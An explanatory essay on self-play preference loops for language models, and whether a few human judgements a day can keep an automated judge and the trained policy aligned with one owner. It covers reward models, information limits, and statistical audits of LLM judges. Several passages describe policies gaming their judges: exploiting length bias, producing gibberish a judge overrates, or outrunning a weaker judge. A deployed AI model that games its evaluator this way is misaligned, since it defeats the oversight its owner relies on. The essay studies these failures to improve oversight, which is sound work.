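# Can occasional human judgements keep a self-play preference loop aligned with its owner?

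## The loop, its owner and the claim

A self-play preference loop is a way to improve a language model with very little human labour. The model writes several answers to the same request, an automated system picks winners among them, and training makes answers like the winners more likely. The improved model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. These loops grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the sort they choose. People are slow and expensive, so developers have moved much of the comparing to machines. A person may still judge a few comparisons, but it is an open question how much those few judgements can improve the machine's.

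The owner of a loop is the person whose wishes it should serve, and the target is what the owner actually wants, not a score that stands in for it. The policy is the model being trained. The judge is the automated system that picks the better of two outputs, and each of its choices is an automated comparison. A human judgement is such a choice made by a person. Drift is a growing gap between what the loop produces and the target.

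### One round of the loop

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, built a loop simple enough to follow from end to end. Their policy was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their prompts (the requests that the model answers) came from a public collection of about 60,000, which they cut into three parts, one for each round. A round went like this:

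1. The policy wrote five answers to each of some 20,000 prompts.
2. The judge compared the five answers with one another, which gave each answer an average win rate.
3. The program kept the answer with the highest score and the one with the lowest, and threw the other three away.
4. Training raised the probability of an answer that won more than half its comparisons and lowered the probability of one that won less than half.
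5. The new policy replaced the old one and started on the next batch of prompts.

Five answers make ten distinct pairs, so the judge compared about 200,000 pairs a round, none of which a person judged. After three rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, had risen from 17.1% to 28.5%. That test also used an automated judge, built on GPT-4-Turbo. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings using the loop judge's scores. They acknowledge that human evaluation remains the benchmark for quality, but say it is hard to scale and reproduce. Human preferences influenced this loop only through the data used earlier to train the judge and the starting model.

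The judge was PairRM, a small reward model. A reward model is a network that developers train on human judgements until it can predict them. In the standard version it reads a prompt and one output and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human judgements as probable as possible. Since every output gets one number, the formula cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as people sometimes do. PairRM avoids this limitation by reading both outputs together and scoring the pair.

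Developers can also skip the reward model and use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It receives the prompt, both outputs and written instructions, and picks the winner. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, counting each win as a reward of 1 and each loss as 0. Most of the opponents in their runs were other, fixed models, so their setup is closely related to self-play but not identical to it. Because language-model judges tend to favour long answers, they added a rule that gave a reward of 0 to any answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. Even so, when the policy trained against its own starting model, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33% to 49% while the length-corrected rate stayed at about 33%.

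Training can carry a policy a long way from where it began. The usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

KL(p, q) = the average, over outputs y drawn from p, of log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p is the policy and q is a reference, often the model before training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical distributions are 0 nats apart. If a policy gives only outputs that together had a 1% probability under the reference, and keeps their relative proportions, it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference. RLHF training commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty proportional to this distance, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference to raise the judge's score. Zhao and colleagues kept such a penalty, with a weight of only 0.001. The update that Wu and colleagues use measures change from the previous round's policy, so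 the update rule itself does not limit the total distance over many rounds.

### What the loop converges to

Wu and colleagues define success by contests alone. They look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π with the largest value of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

P(π beats π′) is the chance that an output from π wins against an output from a rival π′ on a randomly drawn prompt, and the minimum is that chance against the rival that does best against π. Any policy wins exactly half its contests against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than one half. The solution is a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which shows why the definition works even when preferences are circular.

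The loop approaches this point by reweighting outputs in each round. An output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(η × w), where w is its win rate against the current policy and η sets the step size. With η = 1, the ratio of the probability of an output that wins 70% of the time to that of one that wins 30% grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, in one round.

Building on older work about repeated games, Wu and colleagues prove that any rival beats the average of all the policies from T rounds at most half the time, plus a margin. The bound on that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve it. The proof assumes exact updates, which real training only approximates. It also covers only the average policy, whereas a developer would normally keep the last one.

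The more serious limit for an owner is that every P in the theorem describes the judge's preferences. The judge, which Wu and colleagues call a "preference oracle", may be a human annotator or a language model, and the algebra is the same for both. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The owner would choose A over B in 60% of comparisons, and the judge chooses B over A in 60%. The equilibrium under this judge is to answer B every time. The loop converges as the theorem says, but it turns a mild disagreement between judge and owner into a policy that always gives the answer the owner likes less.

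If the judge's probabilities differ from the owner's by at most ε for every pair of outputs, then under the owner's preferences no rival beats the loop's average policy with probability greater than 1/2 + ε plus the shrinking margin. A developer cannot confirm that the condition holds for every pair, because they can check agreement only on outputs that already exist, and training keeps moving the policy towards new ones, particularly those the judge overrates.

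### A few questions a day

The hope is that a small, steady supply of human judgements can keep the judge, and through it the policy, near the target. The claim is that by judging a few comparisons, the owner supervises all the rest.

Gwern (2025) gives an ambitious version of it in *Guardian Angels*, an essay last revised in June 2026. The essay proposes a personal model that imitates one user's values and preferences and does that user's work on a large scale. When the model is unsure, it asks the user and trains on the answer, so that it need not repeat the mistake. The questions are frequent at first and fall to "a few hard, informative questions per day". Gwern expects more than 99% autonomy from this, but acknowledges that the scheme does not solve alignment in general. It allows the model's values to drift, provided they do so slowly enough not to matter much within one human lifetime.

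A loop with one owner is attractive because there is always somebody to ask, and only that person's opinion counts. Gwern complains that RLHF learns no actual human's preferences, and cites a summarisation study that found people disagreed as much as 35% of the time and gave this as a reason to use machine judges. The complaint also applies to preference loops, because a reward model trained on pooled ratings may model a crowd very well without matching the preferences of the one person who owns the loop.

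The 99% has weaker support. Gwern gives no calculation for it and relies on regret bounds, theorems that limit the total loss from a learner's mistakes when it can consult an expert. The system does not exist either. In summer 2026 Gwern was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on about a gigabyte of text, much of it Gwern's own. The system would also not be a pairwise loop, since it would learn from the owner's writings and answers, with no judge picking winners. The proportion of a great many machine decisions to a handful of human ones does carry over to self-play.

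An earlier proposal, made in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Planning in LLMs*, comes closer to self-play. The post discusses what language models might borrow from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The commenter asked where the improvement in a self-improving loop comes from. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing itself, had a perfect simulator of the game, so more computing always produced more true information about Go. A language model that learns from scratch on another model's verdicts has no comparable source of information, and the commenter expected it to produce peculiar gibberish that the other model wrongly rates as good.

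*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that a model improving itself cannot create information it does not already contain. According to the paper, models still gain because they are often better at checking answers than at writing them, so training can bring out ability they already have. That explanation is reasonable for a sum or a proof. But if the judge never learned what the owner wants on some point, more rounds of self-play will not teach it.

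The commenter proposed having a human supply what was missing. The model would build a large tree of arguments, work through the implications, and find the uncertain premise most able to change the conclusion at the root. It would then ask a person about that premise. That one answer can settle many later steps, and the model would train on the resulting tree.

An analogy in the same comment makes the claim look plausible. MuZero, a later program, plays using a learned model of the game instead of a perfect simulator, and that model may have missed some rule of Go. If MuZero occasionally plays a real game and the model is corrected after each wrong prediction, the model may soon work as well as the true rules. In the preference loop, a judge would correspond to the learned model, and the owner's judgements to the real games.

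The analogy is good up to a point, but the rules of Go are few and fixed, and a real game gives an unambiguous result. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, separates feedback from the environment, such as test results, from feedback by AI models and feedback by people. AlphaZero used feedback from the environment, while a preference loop uses feedback from an AI model, with a little from a person. Liu and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the evaluation criteria and the actual objective can misdirect improvement.

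### Twenty judgements out of 10,000

For example, a loop might make 10,000 automated comparisons a day, of which its owner judges 20, or 0.2%. At a minute each, this takes 20 minutes, whereas judging all of them would take about 167 hours. The loop would be 99.8% autonomous, which is within Gwern's figure.

Now suppose the judge picks the wrong winner in 10% of comparisons, which is 1,000 errors a day. Twenty comparisons drawn at random would contain about two of these. If the owner only reversed those two, the other 998 would still go into training. The claim therefore cannot rest on the owner correcting mistakes one at a time. A human judgement has to affect more than the comparison it is about, and there are four ways it might do so.

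The owner's choices can train the judge. They go into the reward model's training data, or into a language-model judge's instructions as examples, and change how the judge decides later comparisons. An update of this sort is a refresh if it uses new human judgements of the policy's current outputs. Gwern's plan to train on every answer has the same purpose, but it trains the personal model directly on the answers.

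The owner's judgements can measure the judge's error. In an audit, the owner judges a random sample of comparisons and counts how often the judge chose differently. This doesn't change the policy, but the owner learns how far to trust the 9,980 verdicts that nobody checked. The sample has to be random. The day's 20 hardest comparisons might be more useful for training the judge, but its error rate on them would probably be higher than its overall rate.

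Human input can anchor the training data. Pairs the owner has judged and text the owner has written can go into the policy's training without passing through the judge. Human-made examples used this way are anchor data. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 self-play method by Chen and colleagues that relies on them throughout, always counting human-written answers as winners and the policy's own answers as losers. Gwern suggests a lighter approach, replaying a personal model's conversations with itself up to the point where they go wrong and having the owner write the responses from there.

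The owner can also use the judgements to stop the loop. If the outputs in the day's 20 comparisons look worse than last week's, the owner can halt training or go back to a saved policy. Neither the judge nor the policy has to learn anything for this to work. But the damage must be visible in 20 comparisons, and the owner must notice it while there is still a good policy to go back to.

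## How one human judgement spreads to many automated comparisons

When the owner's choices train the judge, each one affects comparisons the owner will never see. This happens because a reward model computes a score from weighted features of the text. Training on one choice changes those weights, which the model also uses in every other comparison.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a final layer on top of it. The frozen part turns a prompt and an output into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. Suppose the owner prefers A to B, and Δ is the embedding of A minus the embedding of B. One training step on the Bradley–Terry formula changes the weights by

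η × (1 − p) × Δ

where p is the probability the judge gave to the owner's choice beforehand and η sets the step size. For another pair of outputs, with embedding difference Δ′, the gap between the two scores shifts by

η × (1 − p) × (Δ · Δ′)

The product Δ · Δ′ is large when both pairs differ strongly in the same features, and zero when they differ in unrelated ones. If the judge already assigned a choice a probability p near 1, learning from that choice changes almost nothing.

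For example, a judge's embedding might have just three numbers, which measure an answer's brevity, bluntness and humour. All the weights start at zero, so the judge gives each answer in a comparison a 50% chance of winning. The owner then picks an answer that is one unit briefer and one unit blunter than its rival. With η = 1, the weights on brevity and bluntness rise to 0.5. If two new answers differ only by one unit of brevity, the judge now gives the briefer one a 62% chance, whatever the topic. If they differ only in humour, each still has a 50% chance. But if the owner only cared about brevity, the judge will wrongly favour blunt answers until a later choice separates the two features.

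A few human choices can guide many automated comparisons only if a small number of weights, on features the judge's network already computes, is enough to reproduce the owner's choices. The weights cannot express a preference about anything the embedding leaves out. New outputs also have to resemble the ones the owner judged, because the owner's choices give no information about features that never varied among those outputs.

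### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work on a large scale, using simulated robots and Atari video games instead of text. A person compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a policy controlling the robot or playing the game. A reward model trained on those comparisons scored every moment of the policy's behaviour, and the policy trained on the scores. All this ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing clips of what the policy was currently doing.

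On eight robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The policy learned a good deal on most of the games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A typical comparison took contractors three to five seconds, so each run required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

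People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. In an Atari run of 50 million time steps, they made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips. Those clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run, and the policy took about 9,000 steps for every comparison.

The backflip experiment is the closest to the case of an owner with a wish only they know, because nobody had a reward function for it. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

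The robot tasks suited the method because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, their true rewards were all simple functions (second-degree polynomials) of the numbers the reward model received. In the Atari games the reward model received the pixels on the screen instead, which may partly explain why those games took eight times as many comparisons.

The researchers also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. There were about as many as in a normal run, and all were correct because a program made them using the true reward. The policy still performed poorly. As it improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not contain, and the reward model had captured only part of what mattered there. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same volley endlessly.

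### How simple is one person's taste?

The contractors worked from short written instructions, for example that the robot should move right as fast as possible. A person's taste in essays or advice could be much harder to specify. Many researchers hope that people differ in only a few ways, so that a handful of numbers would describe any owner.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, built a reward model on this idea. It learns a small set of B scoring functions from many people's choices, and predicts each person's reward as a weighted mixture:

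reward for person i = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

Everyone shares the functions R, and only the weights w are personal. For a new person, the developer fits only the B weights, which should take very few comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) independently proposed nearly the same design. Bose and colleagues tested their design on PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They reported that it predicted 71% of new people's choices from about four examples each, compared with 61% for a single reward model trained on everyone.

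Those numbers are not safe to rely on. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model that LoRe had started from. Correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had affected their published figures. Other work has relied on those figures, including *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024), whose current version lists LoRe among the findings that motivate its assumption of a few latent factors.

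The bug also shows how human choices can spread the wrong lesson. The held-out comparisons had the same stray brackets, so the judge got an excellent score on the usual test. A policy's fresh outputs would not have had the brackets, so the judge would have been little use on them.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested the idea themselves. They split each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part, and measured what each contributed to accuracy. On Community Alignment, another large preference collection, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The common part raised accuracy by three percentage points over the off-the-shelf reward model, from about 64% to 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they fitted the personal part for a new person from five comparisons,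 predictions got slightly worse. The personal part didn't help even for people with more than 250 comparisons, and it gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

Their method can find strong, simple personal preferences. When they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that it could miss weaker preferences, or ones the embedding represents badly. Even so, the result is discouraging for a loop with a single owner, because the choices improved the judge only by teaching it what people in general like. That improvement also didn't transfer to Community Alignment, where the weights fitted on PRISM did worse than the off-the-shelf model.

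The idea works better with pictures. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. More than half of them rated jokes, but the clearest results concern faces and artworks. A model described each person with four numbers, which it could infer from 10 to 20 of that person's judgements. For the attractiveness of faces, 20 ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.59 to 0.62. The gain for artworks was about three times as large. In both cases, predictions also improved for images the person had never rated. Most of these judgements were ratings on a scale, which can carry more information than a choice between two options.

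Higashi also found that people may agree on which features matter but disagree on which end of a feature is better. In one sample, 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population between abstract and figurative art, though the share was much smaller when other people rated the same works. LoRe would need a second scoring function to represent such a person because, unlike the method of Eldagla and colleagues, it doesn't allow negative weights.

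Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) give the most optimistic count for text in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They gave GPT-4o about 18,000 human choices between chatbot answers and had it suggest reasons for each. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. But the categories are so broad that "Clarity" alone covers 474 of the original preferences, and two people who both value clarity can easily disagree about which answer is clearer. The reasons were also GPT-4o's guesses, although 50 human raters, asked to explain a sample of the choices, mostly picked the same ones. I would not infer that 21 numbers describe an owner's taste.

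### Why more automated comparisons add no information

However well the judge generalises, there is a limit on what it can know about the owner. Let T be the target, and let S be everything available to the loop that depends on it: the human judgements, the pretrained model, and any outside feedback, such as the owner's own requests or a reply from one of the owner's clients. Let A be the complete record of automated comparisons. The judge computes A from S, perhaps with some random numbers that have nothing to do with the owner. Then

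I(T; A) ≤ I(T; S)

I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result is the data-processing inequality. Once S is known, A adds no information about T, so S and A together are exactly as informative about T as S alone. A alone cannot be more informative than S and A together, so it is at most as informative as S.

More rounds add no information about the owner, because the policy's new outputs are also computed from S. If the owner judges 20 comparisons in a day and the automated judge decides another 9,980, the 10,000 verdicts contain no more information about the owner than the 20 judgements, the pretrained model and the outside feedback.

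The theorem limits information but does not limit performance. If the owner's choices show a dislike of clichés, a judge that already knows thousands of clichés can penalise all of them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) gives a measured example from a dataset in which each person had answered 500 survey questions. With the full transcript of someone's answers, a small language model exactly predicted 56–57% of that person's answers to new questions. With a learned representation in place of the transcript, it predicted 62–63%, because it made better use of the same answers.

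Counting automated comparisons as if the owner had made them is a mistake, though. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human labels as draws from human preferences and AI labels as draws from the AI's own preferences, which may differ. Ten thousand automated comparisons measure the AI judge's preferences very precisely. If a developer treats them as the owner's votes, then wherever the judge and the owner disagree, the judge's preference will look like one the owner firmly holds.

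### Twenty choices a day, in bits

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit. It carries that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the owner never errs. If the owner's choice matches the true preference with probability q, an evenly balanced question yields

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

At q = 0.75 this is about 0.19 bits, so 20 choices a day supply just under 4 bits. Learning 1,000 bits would take about 5,300 choices, or 265 days.

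| Reliability of a choice | Bits per choice | Bits per day, at 20 choices | Days to reach a kilobit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 20.0 | 50 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14.3 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 10.6 | 94 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 265 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1,721 |

These figures are best cases, since they assume that every question is a toss-up for the judge and that no two questions overlap. They also depend heavily on how reliable the human answers are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their raters answered at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to the 95% row. For a close call between two decent essays, 75% or less seems more realistic.

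Gwern estimates that the major ways in which people differ, such as personality and moral values, take "perhaps kilobits" to describe. This rough figure draws on Gwern's older essay. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* (2010) estimates that IQ and personality tests yield 1 to 100 bits, and argues that a kilobyte could hold many such measurements and predict a lot about a person. Predicting someone's education or personality scores is easier than predicting which of two paragraphs they would rather sign. Even if the estimate is right, collecting 3 kilobits at 75% reliability would take more than two years of daily questions.

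Written comments provide more information than choices. English text carries roughly 1 bit of information per character, according to the same essay, so an 80-character comment from the owner could carry up to 80 bits, as much as 420 choices at 75% reliability. Most of that information would concern the wording rather than the owner's preferences, but even a small fraction of it would be more than a single choice provides.

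### Starting from a good guess

A pretrained model shortens the task because the owner does not have to teach it what people are like. An early experiment, *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020), found that agents learn information about the preferences of humans in their environment, and that a preference predictor needs less data if it can use this information. Large language models are trained on far more information about people than those agents had.

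Suppose that 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts describe the owner. Learning them with no prior knowledge would take 1,000 bits, or 265 days at 3.8 bits a day. If the pretrained model already predicts each fact with 90% accuracy, only about 469 bits remain, which would take 124 days. More importantly, the judge is right about 90% of the facts before the owner has answered anything.

The 124-day estimate assumes that each question is a toss-up for the model. When the model already expects an answer with 90% confidence, a 75%-reliable answer yields only 0.07 bits. At twenty such answers a day, supplying the missing 469 bits would take at least 335 days, longer than starting from nothing. The good guess saves the owner time only if the questions cover points the model is unsure about, or if the owner can accept the remaining errors.

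*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports how well models guessed the answers of 1,052 Americans to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. Models that received a two-hour interview with each person, about 6,500 words long, scored 0.83 for normalised accuracy. Models that received only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews added 0.09 to what a few facts and general knowledge had already achieved.

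Much of the 0.74 probably reflects how alike people's answers are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a harder test, which measured how well models could predict who would score higher or lower than others. Detailed personal data helped, but the models' answers correlated with the real people's only about as strongly as height does with intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar with personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to the population's typical answers or to their own defaults, and their average error could be low even when they had captured little about the individual.

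So the head start moves the judge towards a typical person's tastes. An owner with ordinary tastes may need to correct it only occasionally. An owner who prefers abstract art when most people do not would start with a judge biased against it, and might need to make many choices just to bring the judge back to neutral.

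## Correcting the automated judge with a random human sample

An owner with unusual tastes may need months to teach a judge what they like, but they can measure its error much sooner by auditing a random sample of its judgements. The owner can then use the average difference between their judgements and the judge's in that sample to correct the judge's average over all the comparisons, including the thousands the owner never saw.

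### A corrected win rate

Suppose the owner wants to know whether a week of training has improved the policy. A natural measure is the new policy's win rate against last week's version, meaning the share of prompts on which the owner would prefer the new answer. An audit could go like this:

1. Both versions answer 10,000 prompts, and the judge picks the better answer to each. It prefers the new policy's answer 62% of the time.
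2. A program draws 200 of these comparisons at random, and the owner judges them without seeing the judge's choices.
3. On those 200, the judge preferred the new policy 60% of the time and the owner 51%, so the judge overrated it by nine points.
4. Subtracting nine points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let h be 1 if the owner prefers the new policy's answer and 0 if not, and let j be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With N automated comparisons and n human ones,

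corrected win rate = (average of j over all N) + (average of h − j over the n)

Because the sample is random, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the error in the first. The result is therefore right on average no matter how bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it noisier.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a similar estimator by treating the owner's verdicts on the other 9,800 comparisons as missing data. Every comparison contributes the judge's verdict, and those the owner checked also contribute h − j divided by the probability of a check. That probability is 2% here, so each difference is multiplied by 50. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it stays valid if either the predictions or the assumed probabilities are correct. In an audit, the owner's program sets the probabilities, so they are correct by design.

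The judge's contribution is extra precision. Let σ² be the variance of the owner's verdicts and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the owner's. If N is much larger than n, and the program gives the judge's verdicts the best weight (close to zero for a judge that barely correlates with the owner), then

variance of the corrected win rate ≈ σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n

For a win rate near 50%, σ is 0.5, so 200 human judgements alone give a standard error of 0.5/√200, or 3.5 percentage points. Adding a judge with ρ² = 0.5 reduces this to 2.5 points, which would otherwise take 400 human judgements. The true value lies within two standard errors about 95% of the time, so even with that judge, a corrected win rate of 53% is compatible with no improvement. At 20 judgements a day, the owner would need ten days to make the 200 judgements.

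If the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus one. This gives the following figures for 200 human judgements:

| Judge's accuracy | ρ² | Standard error, in points | Human judgements needed for this without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 3.2 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2.8 | 313 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2.5 | 392 |
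| 90% | 0.64 | 2.1 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1,053 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find when a judge is worth including. As a rule of thumb, ρ² should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Under the table's assumptions, those thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% accuracy. Arawjo's software does not report statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. One day's 20 judgements would meet that minimum, but the standard error would be 11 points without a judge and about 8 points with one at ρ² = 0.5.

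Accuracy here means agreement with the owner's recorded choices, which are noisy. If those choices match the owner's real preference only 75% of the time, even a perfect judge cannot get above ρ² = 0.25. Combining its judgements with 200 human judgements would then give at most the precision of 267 human judgements alone.

Arawjo warns strongly against using a judge's raw scores as if people had given them, as some researchers do after checking that the judge agrees well with people. With 10,000 automated comparisons, the raw win rate has a standard error of only half a percentage point, so a two-point bias towards the new policy will look like a definite improvement. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, Arawjo found that the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

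### Why a judge rarely does better than doubling the sample

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what a judge can add. Their subtitle is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". In their setting, each of the policy's outputs has a true score of 1 or 0, which a person can supply, and the judge gives a cheap score of 1 or 0. The person scores a random sample. Let b be the policy's true average score, and let a be the proportion of outputs on which the judge's score matches the true one. Then

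if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The variance is proportional to 1 − ρ², so such a judge can at most halve it, which is equivalent to doubling the number of human judgements. More automated scores do not raise this limit. Changing the formula would not help either, because Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator based only on these scores has a lower variance than the optimally weighted prediction-powered one.

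A judge that makes as many errors as the policy has failures cannot count those failures precisely. For example, a policy might fail on 10% of its prompts, while the judge catches every failure but also wrongly rejects another 10% of the outputs. The judge and the policy are then both right 90% of the time, but half of the judge's rejections are false alarms. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each human judgement combined with the judge is worth 1.8 human judgements used alone.

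The condition a ≤ b means the judge is no better at judging than the policy is at its task. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that surpass the models grading them. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from 2 to 8. Judging may also be much easier than doing the task, in which case the theorem does not apply.

A preference loop often falls outside the theorem too. When two versions of a policy are about equally good, b is a win rate near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with the owner more often than that. But the variance formula still holds, and the table shows that a judge needs about 85% accuracy to double the sample. GPT-4 agreed with experts at roughly that rate on MT-Bench, a test that compares chatbot answers, and Dorner and colleagues found that its judgements there nearly doubled the sample for some models but never fully did.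 On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no judging more than doubled the sample only when leading models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

Kim calculated how many human judgements a better judge would save. An owner who wants the precision of 200 human judgements needs 65 if a judge with ρ² = 0.7 (about 92% accuracy on the table's assumptions) adds 2,000 automated ones. Unlimited automated judgements would reduce this only to 60, because the requirement never falls below 200 × (1 − ρ²). With a poor judge, extra automated judgements save very few human ones. If ρ² = 0.1 and the owner wants the precision of 100 human judgements, doubling the automated judgements from 200 to 400 reduces the human ones needed from 95 to 92.

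High agreement between the judge and humans does not guarantee a useful ρ². Suppose the policy wins 95% of its comparisons by human judgement, and the judge awards it a win at random 95% of the time. The judge and the humans then agree in 90.5% of cases, and the judge's average is exactly right. But ρ is zero, so an owner who did not already know that the average was right would gain nothing from the judge.

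Dorner and colleagues describe a worse case that could arise in a loop whose policy has become more accurate than its judge. Several policies answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. They differ only in how often they are right where the judge is wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as wrong, so it ranks the best policy last.

### Why more automated judging does not reveal the bias

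A developer might hope to remove the judge's bias without troubling the owner, for example by estimating how much it favours long answers and subtracting that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that the judge's comparisons of a fixed set of answers cannot provide this estimate. They used a Bradley–Terry model in which the judge's score for an answer is

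apparent quality = true quality + c × length

where c is the strength of the bias. Suppose a long answer has an apparent quality one unit above a short one's. The long answer may really be better by one unit, with c at zero. Or the two may be equally good, with the judge adding one unit for length. Both explanations predict that the long answer wins 73% of the time. Any change in c can be cancelled in this way by changing the true qualities, so no number of comparisons can settle the matter. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of c fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

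Debiasing software still produces an answer because it assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. The correction did more harm than good once the correlation between the two exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. If an owner prefers thorough answers, the correction could therefore remove part of what they want.

Xu and colleagues devised a test that uses human labels to check whether a correction is justified. With ten or more trusted labels, it never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials. They also found that they could measure c without human labels by writing the same content at two lengths and having the judge compare both versions with other answers. But this only measures how much length sways the judge, and the owner has to decide whether length should count. Position bias, where the judge prefers an answer because it comes first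 or second, is simpler to measure because a program can swap the order.

These corrections matter most for cheap judges. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges. After correction, the share of best answers identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap but competent judges, while the strongest models gained nothing. People who run self-play loops have a strong reason to use cheap judges, because the loops need so many comparisons.

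Adding more automated judges doesn't replace the owner either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 language models three sets of language-inference questions that many people had also answered. Measured by their errors against the accepted answers, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes. The panel's mix of answers matched the human mix about as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would, and by extrapolation an unlimited panel would be worth just under 4 people at best.

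The usual formula for correlated votes makes this less surprising. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.45, nine judges are worth 2.0 votes, 32 are worth 2.1, and no panel can exceed 2.2. An earlier analysis by Kohli, which Li and colleagues cite, did find about two votes among nine judges. The shared part of the error is the part an owner most needs to know about, and a panel's internal agreement does not expose it.

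### Random checks as a training signal

Random human checks can also train the policy. Paul Christiano developed this idea in blog posts later copied to the website Arbital. There, *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that has a small probability, such as 0.001%, of consulting a person before each action. Even then, the system acts on its own prediction of what the person would say, so it never has to wait for a reply. One person could oversee thousands of these systems. The probability cannot fall to zero, because the system needs real answers to learn from and the person needs to stay in practice.

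The program should choose what to check at random, and only after the policy has acted. As Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the checked outputs are then a fair sample of everything the policy does. If the policy performs well on them, it must also perform well on the rest, at least on average. Christiano also points out, in Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, that rare checks can be thorough. An owner who checks 20 outputs out of 10,000 can spend 500 times as long on each as one who checks them all, or can wait to see how advice turns out before scoring it.

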